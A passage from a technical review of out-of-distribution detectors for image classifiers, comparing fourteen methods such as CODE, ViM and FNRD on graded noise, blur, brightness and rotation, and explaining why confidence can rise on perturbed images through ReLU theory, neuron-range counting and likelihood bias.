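KNN measures distance to training images in feature space, and MDS measures Mahalanobis distance to class averages. Gram checks how features in the hidden layers vary together. FNRD, the fractional neuron region distance, records each neuron's range of values on the training images, then computes the share of neurons whose values on a new image fall outside that range. Its confidence score is one minus that share.

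ViM combines features and logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, find the main directions in which the training features vary and split each new feature vector into a part along those directions and a leftover part, $r$. The length of the leftover becomes an extra logit for an imaginary "OOD" class. ViM puts images in the same order as this simpler score:

$$\log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_N}\right) - \alpha \lVert r \rVert$$

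The constant $\alpha$ scales the extra logit so that its average over the training images equals the average of the largest ordinary logit. The first term is the energy score, so comparing ViM with energy shows roughly what the leftover part contributes.

### CODE and its patterns

Xu-Darme and colleagues' detector, CODE, checks whether an image contains the visual patterns that usually go with its class. It extends *PARTICUL* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2022), an algorithm designed to find recurring parts of objects, such as a bird's legs, without part labels. The classifier's last convolutional layer produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image. PARTICUL learns a handful of filters and compares each one with every vector in the grid. Training pushes each filter to respond strongly in one small region, and different filters to respond in different regions. Without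 the second requirement, every filter trained on CUB-200 ended up detecting the bird's head.

To turn a filter's response into a confidence score, the first 2023 paper uses the filter's strongest response $H$ on the new image, along with the mean $\mu$ and a measure of spread $\sigma$ of its strongest responses on training images:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(H-\mu)/\sigma}}$$

A response equal to the training mean gives 0.5, and a response $2\sigma$ below it gives 0.12. The detector's score is the average of these values over its filters. The paper tests one version with four or six filters for the whole dataset and a class-based version with four or six filters for each class. The class-based version uses only the filters of the predicted class.

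CODE also learns filters for each class, but it combines the scores of all classes, weighted by their softmax probabilities. On ImageNet, this raised the average AUROC for far-OOD datasets to 84.4, from 77.3 when using the predicted class alone. CODE can also show a user which pattern is missing from an image, next to a training image that contains it. None of the other thirteen detectors has a comparable feature.

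Xu-Darme and colleagues call CODE OOD-agnostic, meaning that it needs no OOD examples. Its training uses none, but they tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 to choose the weight of the requirement that filters respond to different regions, so OOD data played a small part in its design.

### Fourteen detectors on three datasets

The table condenses the second paper's results. It flips the sign of correlations that should be negative, so 1 is a perfect score and a negative score means confidence mostly moved the wrong way. The "published average" column comes from Xu-Darme and colleagues. The other columns are averages over the datasets, calculated from their table.

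| Detector | Noise | Blur | Brightness | Rotation | Published average | Average without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| DICE | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| KNN | 0.46 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| ReAct | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Energy | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
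| MSP | −0.27 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| MaxLogit | −0.01 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| KLM (CIFAR only) | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| ODIN | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| GradNorm | −0.03 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Gram (CIFAR only) | −1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| FNRD | 1.00 | −0.07 | −0.29 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| MDS | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

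The better detectors differ little on blur and brightness. Ten of the fourteen average at least 0.86 on blur and at least 0.97 on brightness. On noise, the same ten range from −1.00 to 0.93, so noise accounts for much of the difference in their overall averages.

The blur scores may reflect the blur scale more than the detectors. Seven detectors have a blur correlation of exactly −0.88 on CIFAR-10, and seven have exactly −0.78 on CIFAR-100. Detectors that work so differently are unlikely to share these values unless mostly the same levels were out of order for all of them. On ImageNet, five detectors have a correlation of −0.93. If the second paper used the first paper's nine blur levels, a curve that falls steadily but has its last three levels in reverse order would give this value. Those three levels barely differ, so it would be unwise to treat 0.86 and 0.92 as different grades of detector.

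FNRD and MDS are the only detectors with a perfect score on noise, but they rank last on blur and have the two lowest averages. A test that used only noise would therefore have ranked them joint first.

### Confidence that moves the wrong way

Of the 200 correlations in the second paper, 21 have the wrong sign, and ten of these involve noise. MSP's correlation with noise should be negative but is 0.71 on ImageNet. Gram's is 1.0 on both CIFAR datasets, so its average confidence rose at every step as the images became noisier. MDS's correlation with blur should also be negative but is 0.98 on ImageNet. GradNorm's correlation with brightness is −1.0 on CIFAR-10, so its confidence rose steadily as the images became darker.

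These failures are worse than a correlation near zero. A detector whose score doesn't respond to noise gives no warning about noisy images, but Gram's average confidence moved towards acceptance as the noise grew and was highest at the heaviest noise tested. The causes differ between detectors, and Xu-Darme and colleagues say they have no satisfactory explanation for Gram.

On ImageNet, confidence wrongly rises with noise for six of the twelve detectors with results: MSP, MaxLogit, energy, ODIN, DICE and GradNorm. All six depend on the classifier's output or on gradients computed from it. ViM, KNN, MDS and FNRD, which examine features or neuron activations directly, all have correlations of −0.99 or −1.0. CODE, which also looks for patterns in the features, has −0.85, and ReAct, which caps the features before computing the energy, has −0.25.

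Detectors that use features are not consistently better at tracking noise on the CIFAR datasets. DICE has a noise correlation of −0.97 on CIFAR-10 and −0.99 on CIFAR-100, while KNN has only −0.36 and −0.02. Gram, which also uses hidden features, has the worst noise results of all. ViM, which adds the leftover part of the features to energy, does better than energy on all three datasets. The noise correlation goes from −0.62 with energy to −0.78 with ViM on CIFAR-10, from −0.32 to −1.0 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.63 to −1.0 on ImageNet. ViM is therefore a better choice than energy if noise is the main worry, at least with these three classifiers.

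### CODE's lead depends on rotation

CODE has the highest published average correlation, at 0.75, compared with 0.69 for ViM. ViM leads when the two rotation scales are excluded. Averaging the nine published correlations that remain for each detector gives 0.93 for ViM and 0.90 for CODE.

CODE's lead over ViM comes from the two rotation scales on ImageNet. With the signs adjusted, CODE's fifteen correlations sum to 11.19 and ViM's to 10.42, a difference of 0.77. The two rotation scales give CODE an advantage of 0.82, so ViM is ahead by 0.05 on the rest combined.

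Removing rotation is perhaps harsh. Averaging the two rotation scales into one, so that each of the four kinds of perturbation counts equally, puts CODE ahead by 0.80 to 0.78. All three rankings are defensible, but they are weak evidence that one detector is better, because the winner changes with the weight given to rotation and the paper reports no repeated runs for these correlations.

Rotation is also where every detector does badly. MSP, the simplest method in the table, has the best average, at 0.56. Confidence doesn't fall steadily as an image turns towards 180 degrees, which lowers the scores of even the best detectors. These low scores reflect a weakness in the detectors only if a larger rotation always takes an image further from the training data. Otherwise, the averages without rotation are the fairer comparison.

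The first paper gives no overall averages, but its results follow the same pattern. Averaged over the three datasets with ResNet50, the class-based detector with six patterns per class scores 0.73 on the full set of perturbations, MSP 0.70, the version with six patterns for the whole dataset 0.55, energy 0.54 and FNRD −0.02. Without rotation, MSP scores 0.71 and the class-based detector 0.68. In both papers, each paper's own pattern-based detector ranks first with rotation included and second without it.

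### Missing runs and the authors' own detectors

Gram and KLM did not finish in time on ImageNet, so their published averages cover ten correlations instead of fifteen. Yang and colleagues had obtained cross-dataset results on ImageNet for both methods, but the perturbation test needs far more computation. With the levels used in the first paper, the detector has to score every image in 46 versions of each test set.

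The gap matters because ImageNet raised the average of ten of the twelve detectors that finished, but lowered MDS's a great deal. On the two CIFAR datasets, where both have results, MDS leads Gram by 0.30 to 0.24, although Gram is ahead in the full table by 0.24 to 0.20. KLM's rank is more reliable because its 0.53 is level with MSP and MaxLogit on the same data. DICE has the best average on the CIFAR datasets, 0.69, followed by CODE with 0.67 and ViM with 0.66, so first place in the full table depends on ImageNet as well as on rotation.

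Xu-Darme and colleagues designed the benchmark and also built CODE, the detector that came first. Machine learning papers often introduce a method together with a new test for it, and nothing in the results suggests that they chose the perturbations to suit CODE. One of them, Darryl Hond, had also helped to develop FNRD, which finished second from last. Still, the people who design a benchmark decide how much each part counts, and here the weight given to rotation was enough to decide which detector came first. A repeat of the test by an independent group would be more persuasive than arguments about the designers' motives.

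CODE does less well on tests its authors didn't design. In the cross-dataset comparison in the same paper, its average AUROC with four patterns per class is 80.0 on near-OOD datasets and 86.8 on far-OOD datasets, which puts it eighth and tenth of the fourteen detectors. Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that the three best methods on near-OOD datasets, KNN, ViM and ReAct, also do well on perturbations. Across all fourteen detectors, the Spearman correlation between the averages on the two kinds of test is about 0.68 for near-OOD and 0.57 for far-OOD. The two rankings are fairly similar, mostly in which detectors they place low, and differ most on CODE.

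### The same detector with a different classifier

The VGG19 result may be the most important in the first paper. Xu-Darme and colleagues changed only the classifier, keeping the same bird photographs, detectors and perturbations. The table gives the correlations as published, so they should be negative for noise and blur and positive for brightness. Each cell gives the result with ResNet50, then with VGG19.

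| Detector | Noise | Blur | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | −0.24, −1.00 | −0.90, −0.86 | 1.00, 0.98 |
| Energy | 0.12, −1.00 | 0.61, −1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| FNRD | −1.00, −1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | −0.31, −0.98 |
| PARTICUL, six patterns in all | −0.68, −1.00 | 0.95, −1.00 | 0.23, 1.00 |
| PARTICUL, six patterns per class | −0.67, −0.97 | 1.00, −0.96 | 0.67, 1.00 |

With ResNet50, the energy score barely responds to noise and mostly rises with blur, whereas with VGG19 it falls at every step of both. Switching to VGG19 makes an even larger difference to the class-based detector on blur, which goes from a perfect score in the wrong direction to a nearly perfect score in the right one. FNRD is the only detector whose faults remain with VGG19, and it does worse on brightness than with ResNet50.

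Classification accuracy can't explain the difference, because ResNet50 identified 83.6% of the test birds correctly and VGG19 identified 83.0%. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that a detector's reliability depends on the classifier's architecture, and they recommend that future work test several architectures. The recommendation is sound, but the explanation is less certain because they trained only one classifier of each architecture on the birds, although they repeated the training of their pattern filters. A second ResNet50 with a different random starting point might have behaved more like the VGG19.

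Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues that tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers. All 56 were ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained, yet no detector was best for every training recipe. Architecture alone is therefore unlikely to explain why detector rankings change between classifiers.

The second paper can't separate these influences either, because the classifier changes along with the dataset. FNRD averages −0.08 on CIFAR-10 and −0.01 on CIFAR-100, both with an eighteen-layer ResNet, but 0.71 on ImageNet with a ResNet50, where only CODE, KNN and ViM do better. A deeper network alone isn't enough to make the detector track the perturbation, because FNRD's confidence rose with blur on all three ResNet50 datasets in the first paper. MSP is just as inconsistent. Its seven noise correlations across the two papers range from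 −1.00 for birds with VGG19 to 0.71 for ImageNet with ResNet50.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that part of this can be predicted from the classifier's features. During training, the feature vectors for images of the same class tend to bunch together, while the class averages spread apart and line up with the weights of the last layer. This is called neural collapse, and it goes further in some networks than in others. They took eight measurements of it from each classifier's training data and found that classifiers with similar measurements tended to have similar detector rankings. Detectors based on class averages or decision boundaries did better when the collapse was stronger, while weaker collapse favoured methods based on gradients or on the main directions of the features.

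They then used these measurements to choose detectors. A simple model fitted to VGG-13 classifiers shortlisted detectors for each ResNet-18 classifier without using any OOD data for it. They measured how far the best detector on each shortlist fell short of the best one available. This gap was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector used in every case. That is good evidence that the choice of detector should depend on the classifier, though they tested it on separate OOD datasets, not graded perturbations.

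In the table of fourteen detectors, MDS, which uses the Mahalanobis distance, averages −0.01 on ImageNet. Earlier researchers also found the method unstable on datasets as large as ImageNet, and later work removed much of the instability by normalising the features before measuring distances. The fourteen detectors don't include a normalised version, so MDS might respond the wrong way to blur because of the scale of this classifier's features, not because it measures distance to a class average.

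## Why can confidence rise as an image gets noisier, blurrier or darker?

Confidence can rise for different reasons in different detectors. Softmax confidence rises when a perturbation pushes the logits further apart, and this provably happens in one common type of network as an input grows without limit. Detectors that count unusual neuron activations become more confident when a perturbation makes activations smaller, and generative models tend to assign higher likelihoods to simpler images. It is harder to tell which effect produced a particular result in the benchmark, because Xu-Darme and colleagues published confidence scores but not the logits or activations behind them.

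### How larger logits raise softmax confidence

Multiplying every logit by the same number changes the softmax probabilities. The table shows the effect on logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Factor | Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | 1 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 2 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 4 | 4.14 |

All three scores rise with the factor, though the order of the classes stays the same. A perturbation that doubled these logits would raise all three scores, even if it made the image harder to recognise.

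Noise could enlarge the logits through the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which most image classifiers apply after each layer. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Random noise pushes a neuron's input down as often as up, but ReLU removes the negative half. If noise makes the input vary around zero in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average output is about 0.4σ, which doubles when σ doubles. Later layers may cancel this increase or amplify it, and MSP rises only if the extra activation favours one class over the others.

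This account is a conjecture, but one comparison in the benchmark partly tests it. On ImageNet, the energy score mostly rose with noise, while the score from ReAct, which caps large feature values before scoring, tended weakly to fall. On CIFAR-100, the energy score already tended weakly to fall, and capping made the fall much more consistent. On CIFAR-10, capping made the fall slightly less consistent. Large feature values therefore seem to be part of the problem on two of the three datasets.

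Xu-Darme and colleagues link MSP's rise under noise to the success of adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to make a classifier fail. The two are only loosely related, because an attacker searches for the pixel changes that raise a chosen logit, whereas random noise isn't designed to raise any particular logit.

### What is proved about ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that softmax confidence approaches 1 as an input grows. Their argument starts from the shape of the function that a ReLU network computes. The network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

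$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

The matrix $V$ has one row per class. Both $V$ and $a$ change from region to region.

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a straight line. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back to it later. There are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From that point the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$. Since $a$ is fixed, the gap between any two classes grows in proportion to $\alpha$, as long as their entries in $Vx$ differ. This is the scaling in the table continued without limit. For almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ with

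$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

The theorem's only condition is that no region's $V$ has two identical rows. If two rows were identical, the difference between those two classes' logits would stay constant, so neither class could take all the probability. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition.

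Dividing the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help, because $\alpha$ eventually outgrows any constant. But not all classifiers have this problem. In radial basis function networks, each training point's influence on the logits fades with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that these networks give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training data, as a classifier should.

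The theorem covers inputs whose pixel values grow, and most of the benchmark's perturbations don't make them grow. Darkening moves $\alpha$ towards zero instead of infinity, so the logits approach the network's output for a black image, which could be confident or not. In a network whose layers add no constants, darkening would shrink all the logits together and MSP would fall. But real networks do add constants, and many pipelines first subtract an average pixel value, so darkening could raise or lower MSP. The theorem doesn't apply to blur either, because blur can't push a pixel value outside the image's existing range.

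Noise comes closest to the theorem's setting. If $n$ is a fixed noise pattern, the noisy image $x + \lambda n$ also moves along a straight line as $\lambda$ grows, and by the same reasoning confidence approaches 1 for almost every $n$. But the benchmark stops at a noise ratio of 1.0, and the theorem doesn't give the value of $\lambda$ at which confidence starts to rise. Hein and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The theorem makes the rise in MSP on noisy ImageNet photographs less surprising, but doesn't predict it.

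They also showed that training can change a classifier's response to noise. They generated images by shuffling the pixels of training images or choosing pixels at random, then smoothed the results. During training they penalised confidence on these images and on the most confidently classified image they could find near each one. This greatly reduced confidence on noise, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar. Differences in training may therefore be one reason the response to noise varies so much between the benchmark's classifiers.

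### When only one feature grows

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the argument to a single growing feature and to more measures of uncertainty. They proved that the largest softmax probability approaches a fixed value as the feature grows. The same is true of three measures computed over a group of networks, such as an ensemble of separately trained models: the variance of their class probabilities, the entropy of their average prediction, and the mutual information, which measures how much they disagree. Averaging several networks is therefore not enough to make uncertainty keep rising with distance.

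Their theorem assumes that the matrix $V$ has no zero entries in the region where the input ends up, so every logit strictly rises or strictly falls as any one feature increases. Confidence is guaranteed to settle at 1 only if the growing feature also affects every class's logit at a different rate. If two classes tied for the fastest rise, they would share the probability in a fixed ratio.

The assumption can fail where a boundary between two predicted classes runs parallel to the growing feature, because increasing that feature doesn't change the prediction there. In a toy dataset with two features, Ulmer and Cinà found at least one zero in $V$ at about 6.3% of the points they plotted. They expect failures to be rare in ReLU networks generally.

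Even when every logit moves in one direction, confidence may not. Suppose a perturbation of strength $t$ gives two classes logits of $2 + t$ and $2t$. Both rise throughout, and the top probability goes as follows:

| Strength $t$ | Logits | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 3, 2 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6, 8 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 8, 12 | 0.98 |

Confidence falls until the two classes are equally likely, then rises as the second becomes the more likely one. This non-monotonic response meets all the conditions above. A tester who stopped at a strength of 2 would conclude that the detector worked.

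### Hospital records multiplied by 10,000

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, had already observed this kind of failure in medical data. They selected 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU, two collections of intensive care records. Their models used the first 48 hours of data to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Each stay had 588 numerical features, such as the average or maximum of a measurement over part of that period.

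To simulate corrupted data, they chose one feature at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every patient in the test set. They then measured how well each model's uncertainty separated the altered records from the originals, and averaged the AUROC over 100 different features. For most models, the AUROC fell as the factor grew and ended far below chance, whereas a good detector's would rise. These models were more certain about patients with the inflated value than about the same patients with the correct one.

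There were four exceptions. Two were an autoencoder and a form of principal component analysis, which model the data instead of predicting deaths. The others were Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a distribution over a network's weights, and an anchored ensemble, whose training keeps its member networks different from one another. Bayes-by-Backprop's success is doubtful because it predicted deaths in MIMIC-III poorly, with an AUROC of 63 compared with 85 for an ordinary network. The anchored ensemble predicted them almost as well as the ordinary network, with an AUROC of 84.

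The experiment is good evidence that the effect the theorems describe happens in practice, but it is weaker evidence about images. A number in a table can be 10,000 times too large, so tabular data can approach the limit that the theorems describe, whereas a pixel value soon reaches the top of its range.

### Why softmax confidence often falls on unfamiliar images

If softmax confidence rose on everything unfamiliar, MSP would do worse than guessing at OOD detection, and it usually does much better. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, offer an explanation based on the features just before the logits. Ignoring constants, the logit for class $i$ is

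$$\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $z$ is the feature vector, $w_i$ is the class's weight vector and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. The length of $z$ multiplies every logit, so it acts like the factor in the first table. Convolutional filters respond most strongly to the patterns they learned in training. Unfamiliar images tend to lack those patterns or to combine them unusually, so $z$ tends to be shorter and to point less clearly towards any class.

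Pearce and colleagues proved that a shorter $z$ always lowers the top probability. They proved a similar result for the angle, but only when the classes' weight vectors are equally long and evenly spread, and only for two, three or very many classes. They found that trained networks come fairly close to that arrangement.

In one example, they trained a small network on three kinds of handwritten digit. The six digits they displayed had feature vectors with lengths between 8.1 and 10.0 and top probabilities that rounded to 1.0. Four pictures of clothing had lengths between 1.3 and 3.9 and top probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99. The separation was less clear when they trained a network on clothing instead. One digit then had a length of 5.8, within the range of the clothing examples, and a top probability of 1.0.

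They also gave a digit classifier more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns, each 9 by 9 pixels. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained digit-like shapes. This supports the idea that the network filters for familiar features, but it doesn't show how average confidence changes as noise is added to a real photograph.

To find out why softmax confidence fails, Pearce and colleagues trained an eighteen-layer ResNet on each of five image datasets and tested it against the other four. Softmax confidence, measured by entropy, had an average AUROC of 88.4, while a density model fitted to the same features scored 92.6. They attribute the 4.2-point difference mainly to features landing in regions where softmax is overconfident, the problem that the ReLU theorems describe. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, up to a perfect score of 100, to overlap,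 where an OOD image has the same features as a training image and no score based on those features can separate them. The 7.4-point figure assumes that the density model is accurate, and a better model might have reduced it.

These tests used unrelated datasets rather than graded perturbations, but the explanation fits much of the benchmark. Blur and darkness weaken the patterns that filters respond to, which should shorten $z$, and MSP did fall steadily under both. Noise hides the learned patterns but also adds activity of its own. If the balance between these two effects differs between classifiers, that would explain why MSP fell at every noise step for birds with VGG19 but rose on ImageNet with ResNet50. Recording the length of $z$ at each noise level would be an easy way to check.

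### Counting neurons outside their usual range

The problem with FNRD is easier to demonstrate. Its confidence falls with every neuron outside its training range, so a perturbation that makes extreme activations smaller can raise it by bringing neurons back inside. Consider an invented detector with four neurons and one test image:

| Neuron | Training range | Activations × 1.5 | Clean image | Activations × 0.8 | Activations × 0.4 |
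|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 5 | 6.0 (out) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| B | 0 to 3 | 5.25 (out) | 3.5 (out) | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 to 8 | 9.0 (out) | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| D | 1 to 2 | 3.3 (out) | 2.2 (out) | 1.76 | 0.88 (out) |
| Confidence | | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

On the clean image, two of the four neurons are out of range, so confidence is 0.50. Reducing every activation by a fifth brings both back into range and raises confidence to 1.00. Increasing every activation by half puts all four out of range, which may explain FNRD's perfect scores on noise.

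Only neuron D can fall below its range when activations become too small, because its range starts above zero. After ReLU, a neuron that was inactive on even one training image has a lower limit of zero, and its activation can't go below that. With tens of thousands of training images, most neurons will probably have a lower limit of zero.

Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that blur and darkening raise FNRD's confidence by construction, since both reduce the size of activations. But in their own ImageNet results, FNRD's confidence fell under both. The arithmetic in the table holds by construction, but whether blur reduces activations in a given network has to be measured. Their second paper uses separate ranges for each class, which are narrower and more likely to start above zero, but this doesn't explain the ImageNet result. FNRD's confidence still rose on CIFAR-100, which has only 500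 training images per class, fewer than most ImageNet classes.

The first paper's pattern detectors also grew more confident as blur increased when used with ResNet50 on bird images. Smaller activations could also explain this, though less obviously. Training rewards a filter for responding more strongly in one place than elsewhere in the image, so only the differences between responses matter, and even the strongest response can be negative. Suppose a filter's strongest response averages −4 on training images, with a spread of 1. If blur halves the features, a response of −4 becomes −2, and the confidence formula gives 0.88 instead of 0.50. This is a conjecture, since Xu-Darme and colleagues don't report the sign of the responses.

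*RangeAD* (2026) presents a detector that also counts out-of-range activations, but it ignores a small share of the training values at each end when setting the limits. One extreme activation therefore can't widen a neuron's range. This should help with neurons that are nearly always active, because their lower limit moves further above zero. But if a neuron is inactive on, say, 30% of training images and the detector trims only 5% from each end, the lower limit is still zero, and a shrinking activation still counts as normal.

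### Distances and gradients

MDS became more confident as images became blurrier on all three datasets, and Xu-Darme and colleagues offer no explanation. One hypothesis is that blur removes the details that distinguish images of the same class from each other, so their features move towards the class average. The Mahalanobis distance could exaggerate this movement because it divides each difference by the usual spread in that direction.

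Suppose a class's features average (5, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. A clean image has features (5, 1), and blurring changes them to (3, 0.25). The ordinary distance to the average doubles, from 1.0 to 2.0. The Mahalanobis distance falls from 2.0 to 1.1, because the blurred image differs from the average mainly in a direction where large differences are common. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance would be more confident about the blurred image than the clean one.

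KNN measures distance in feature space without adjusting for spread, and its confidence fell with blur on all three datasets. This gives some support to the idea that the adjustment causes confidence to rise, but KNN also compares an image with individual training images instead of class averages, so its results don't isolate the cause. Measuring how far features lie from the training clusters is not flawed in general, since the density model of Pearce and colleagues did this and beat softmax confidence on unrelated datasets.

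GradNorm's strangest result is that its confidence rose steadily as CIFAR-10 images became darker. GradNorm compares the softmax output with equal probabilities for all $N$ classes and measures the gradient of the mismatch with respect to the last layer's weights. For class $j$, this gradient is $(p_j - 1/N)\,z$. Adding up the absolute values gives

$$\lVert z \rVert_1 \times \sum_{j} \left| p_j - \frac{1}{N} \right|$$

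where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute feature values. The score is therefore the total size of the features multiplied by how uneven the probabilities are. MSP fell as the same images darkened, which suggests that the probabilities became more even. If so, the total size of the features must have grown for GradNorm to rise.

That seems to conflict with FNRD, where confidence also rose as CIFAR-10 images darkened, supposedly because activations shrank. Both could be true if activity spread across more neurons. For example, feature values of 4, 0, 0 and 0 add up to 4, while four values of 1.5 add up to 6 even though none is as large as 4. Nobody has published the measurements that would settle this.

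The rise in Gram's confidence under noise is the hardest to explain, and Xu-Darme and colleagues could not explain it. Gram checks whether the relationships between pairs of channels fall outside the range seen in training, so one would expect noise to disturb them and lower its confidence. A reversed sign in the code can't be the cause, because it would also have reversed Gram's responses to blur and darkening, which went in the expected direction.

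### Why simple images get high likelihoods

Other detectors use generative models, which learn the distribution of the training images and can assign a likelihood to a new one. These detectors treat a low likelihood as a sign of OOD data. But Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihoods to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Serrà and colleagues later found that likelihood is strongly related to how simple an image is, as measured by the size of its compressed PNG file.

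Likelihood is closely connected with compression, because an ideal compressor needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for an image of probability $p$. Suppose a model gives the correct value of each pixel a probability of 1/4 in a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels are alike, and 1/64 in foliage. A 1,024-pixel image of sky then needs 2,048 bits, and one of foliage needs 6,144. The model assigns the sky image $2^{4096}$ times the probability of the foliage image, even if nearly all its training images showed foliage. Blur and darkening both reduce the differences between neighbouring pixels, so they should raise likelihood, while noise increases those differences and should lower it.

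Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, measured the effect with a modern generative model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C, combining all five severity levels of each kind of damage. The table gives AUROC for raw likelihood and three alternatives. Typicality flags images whose likelihood is unusually high or low. DoSE checks how common the likelihood and two related statistics are among training images. SITN, the paper's own method, uses the model to recover the random noise from which it would have generated an image, then tests whether that noise looks like ordinary Gaussian noise.

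| Damage | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 20 | 68 | 82 | 75 |
| Low contrast | 19 | 69 | 70 | 60 |
| Fog | 33 | 48 | 49 | 64 |
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 |

So a blurred image had a higher likelihood than a clean one in about 80% of pairs. Low contrast, the closest match here to the benchmark's darkening, had nearly the same effect. These figures combine the severity levels, so they don't show whether likelihood rose at every step.

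Bomatter and colleagues also plotted each score against PNG file size for undamaged CIFAR-10 test images. Likelihood, typicality and DoSE were strongly related to file size, while SITN was not. The bias therefore exists even within the training distribution, where the images with the highest likelihoods showed objects on plain backgrounds.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Nalisnick and colleagues argue that the most probable point in a high-dimensional space can be very unlike a typical sample. If the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image were independent draws from a standard bell curve, the most probable image would be all zeros, but nearly every sample would lie about 55 units from it. Others blame errors in the fitted models, or say that likelihood mostly reflects low-level details that are similar across datasets.

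Correcting for PNG file size can improve or worsen detection. With the model trained on CIFAR-10, Bomatter and colleagues found that the correction raised AUROC for detecting SVHN from 10.5 to 78.2. With a model trained on celebrity faces, it lowered AUROC from 17.9 to 7.7 for SVHN and from 72.8 to 22.4 for CIFAR-10. File size is evidently too crude a measure to remove the bias reliably.

Reconstruction scores probably have the same bias. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, and a large error suggests OOD data. Plain images are easier to rebuild, so blur should reduce the error. Darkening also reduces it in the simplest case, where the autoencoder is linear and adds no constants. Multiplying an image by 0.1 then multiplies the rebuilt image by 0.1, so the squared error falls to a hundredth of its original value. The same arithmetic may explain why the autoencoder succeeded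 on the hospital records, where multiplying a feature by 10,000 would normally make the error very large.

None of the fourteen detectors in the benchmark reconstructs the image. ViM comes closest, because part of its score is the error from reconstructing the image's features using only their main directions. Its confidence still fell as images became blurrier and darker, perhaps because the energy term in its score fell by more than this error did.

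## Why does confidence not fall steadily as an image is rotated?

Average confidence can rise partway through a rotation because the rotated image looks familiar again, as an 8 does upside down, or because the rotation procedure damages an image less at some angles than at others. Rotated digits show the first cause clearly. The published experiments on photographs don't separate the two causes.

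In their second paper, Xu-Darme and colleagues report that every method had repeated local peaks in average confidence. The peaks came at 45 degrees on CIFAR-10, at 90 degrees on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and at 180 degrees on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits. The effect seemed largest on CIFAR-100, where no method's correlation between confidence and rotation angle, measured from 0 to 180 degrees, was stronger than −0.32. The average correlation across methods was −0.24 on CIFAR-100, −0.31 on CIFAR-10 and −0.61 on ImageNet. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that the networks may be partly invariant to rotations of these sizes, meaning that their outputs change little.

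In their first paper, Xu-Darme and colleagues found that their pattern detector's confidence on photographs of cars had a local peak at 180 degrees, where the expected V-shaped curve would be lowest. That experiment couldn't have found a peak at 45 degrees, because it tested no angles between 40 and 50. The second paper almost certainly used a different set of angles.

Confidence fell much more steadily on bird photographs. MSP's correlation with rotation angle from 0 to 180 degrees was −0.95 on birds, with both ResNet50 and VGG19, compared with −0.76 on cars and −0.30 on the varied objects of Caltech-101. A correlation of −0.95 allows a small rise near 180 degrees, but confidence must have fallen steadily over most of the range.

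### What rotation does to a square image

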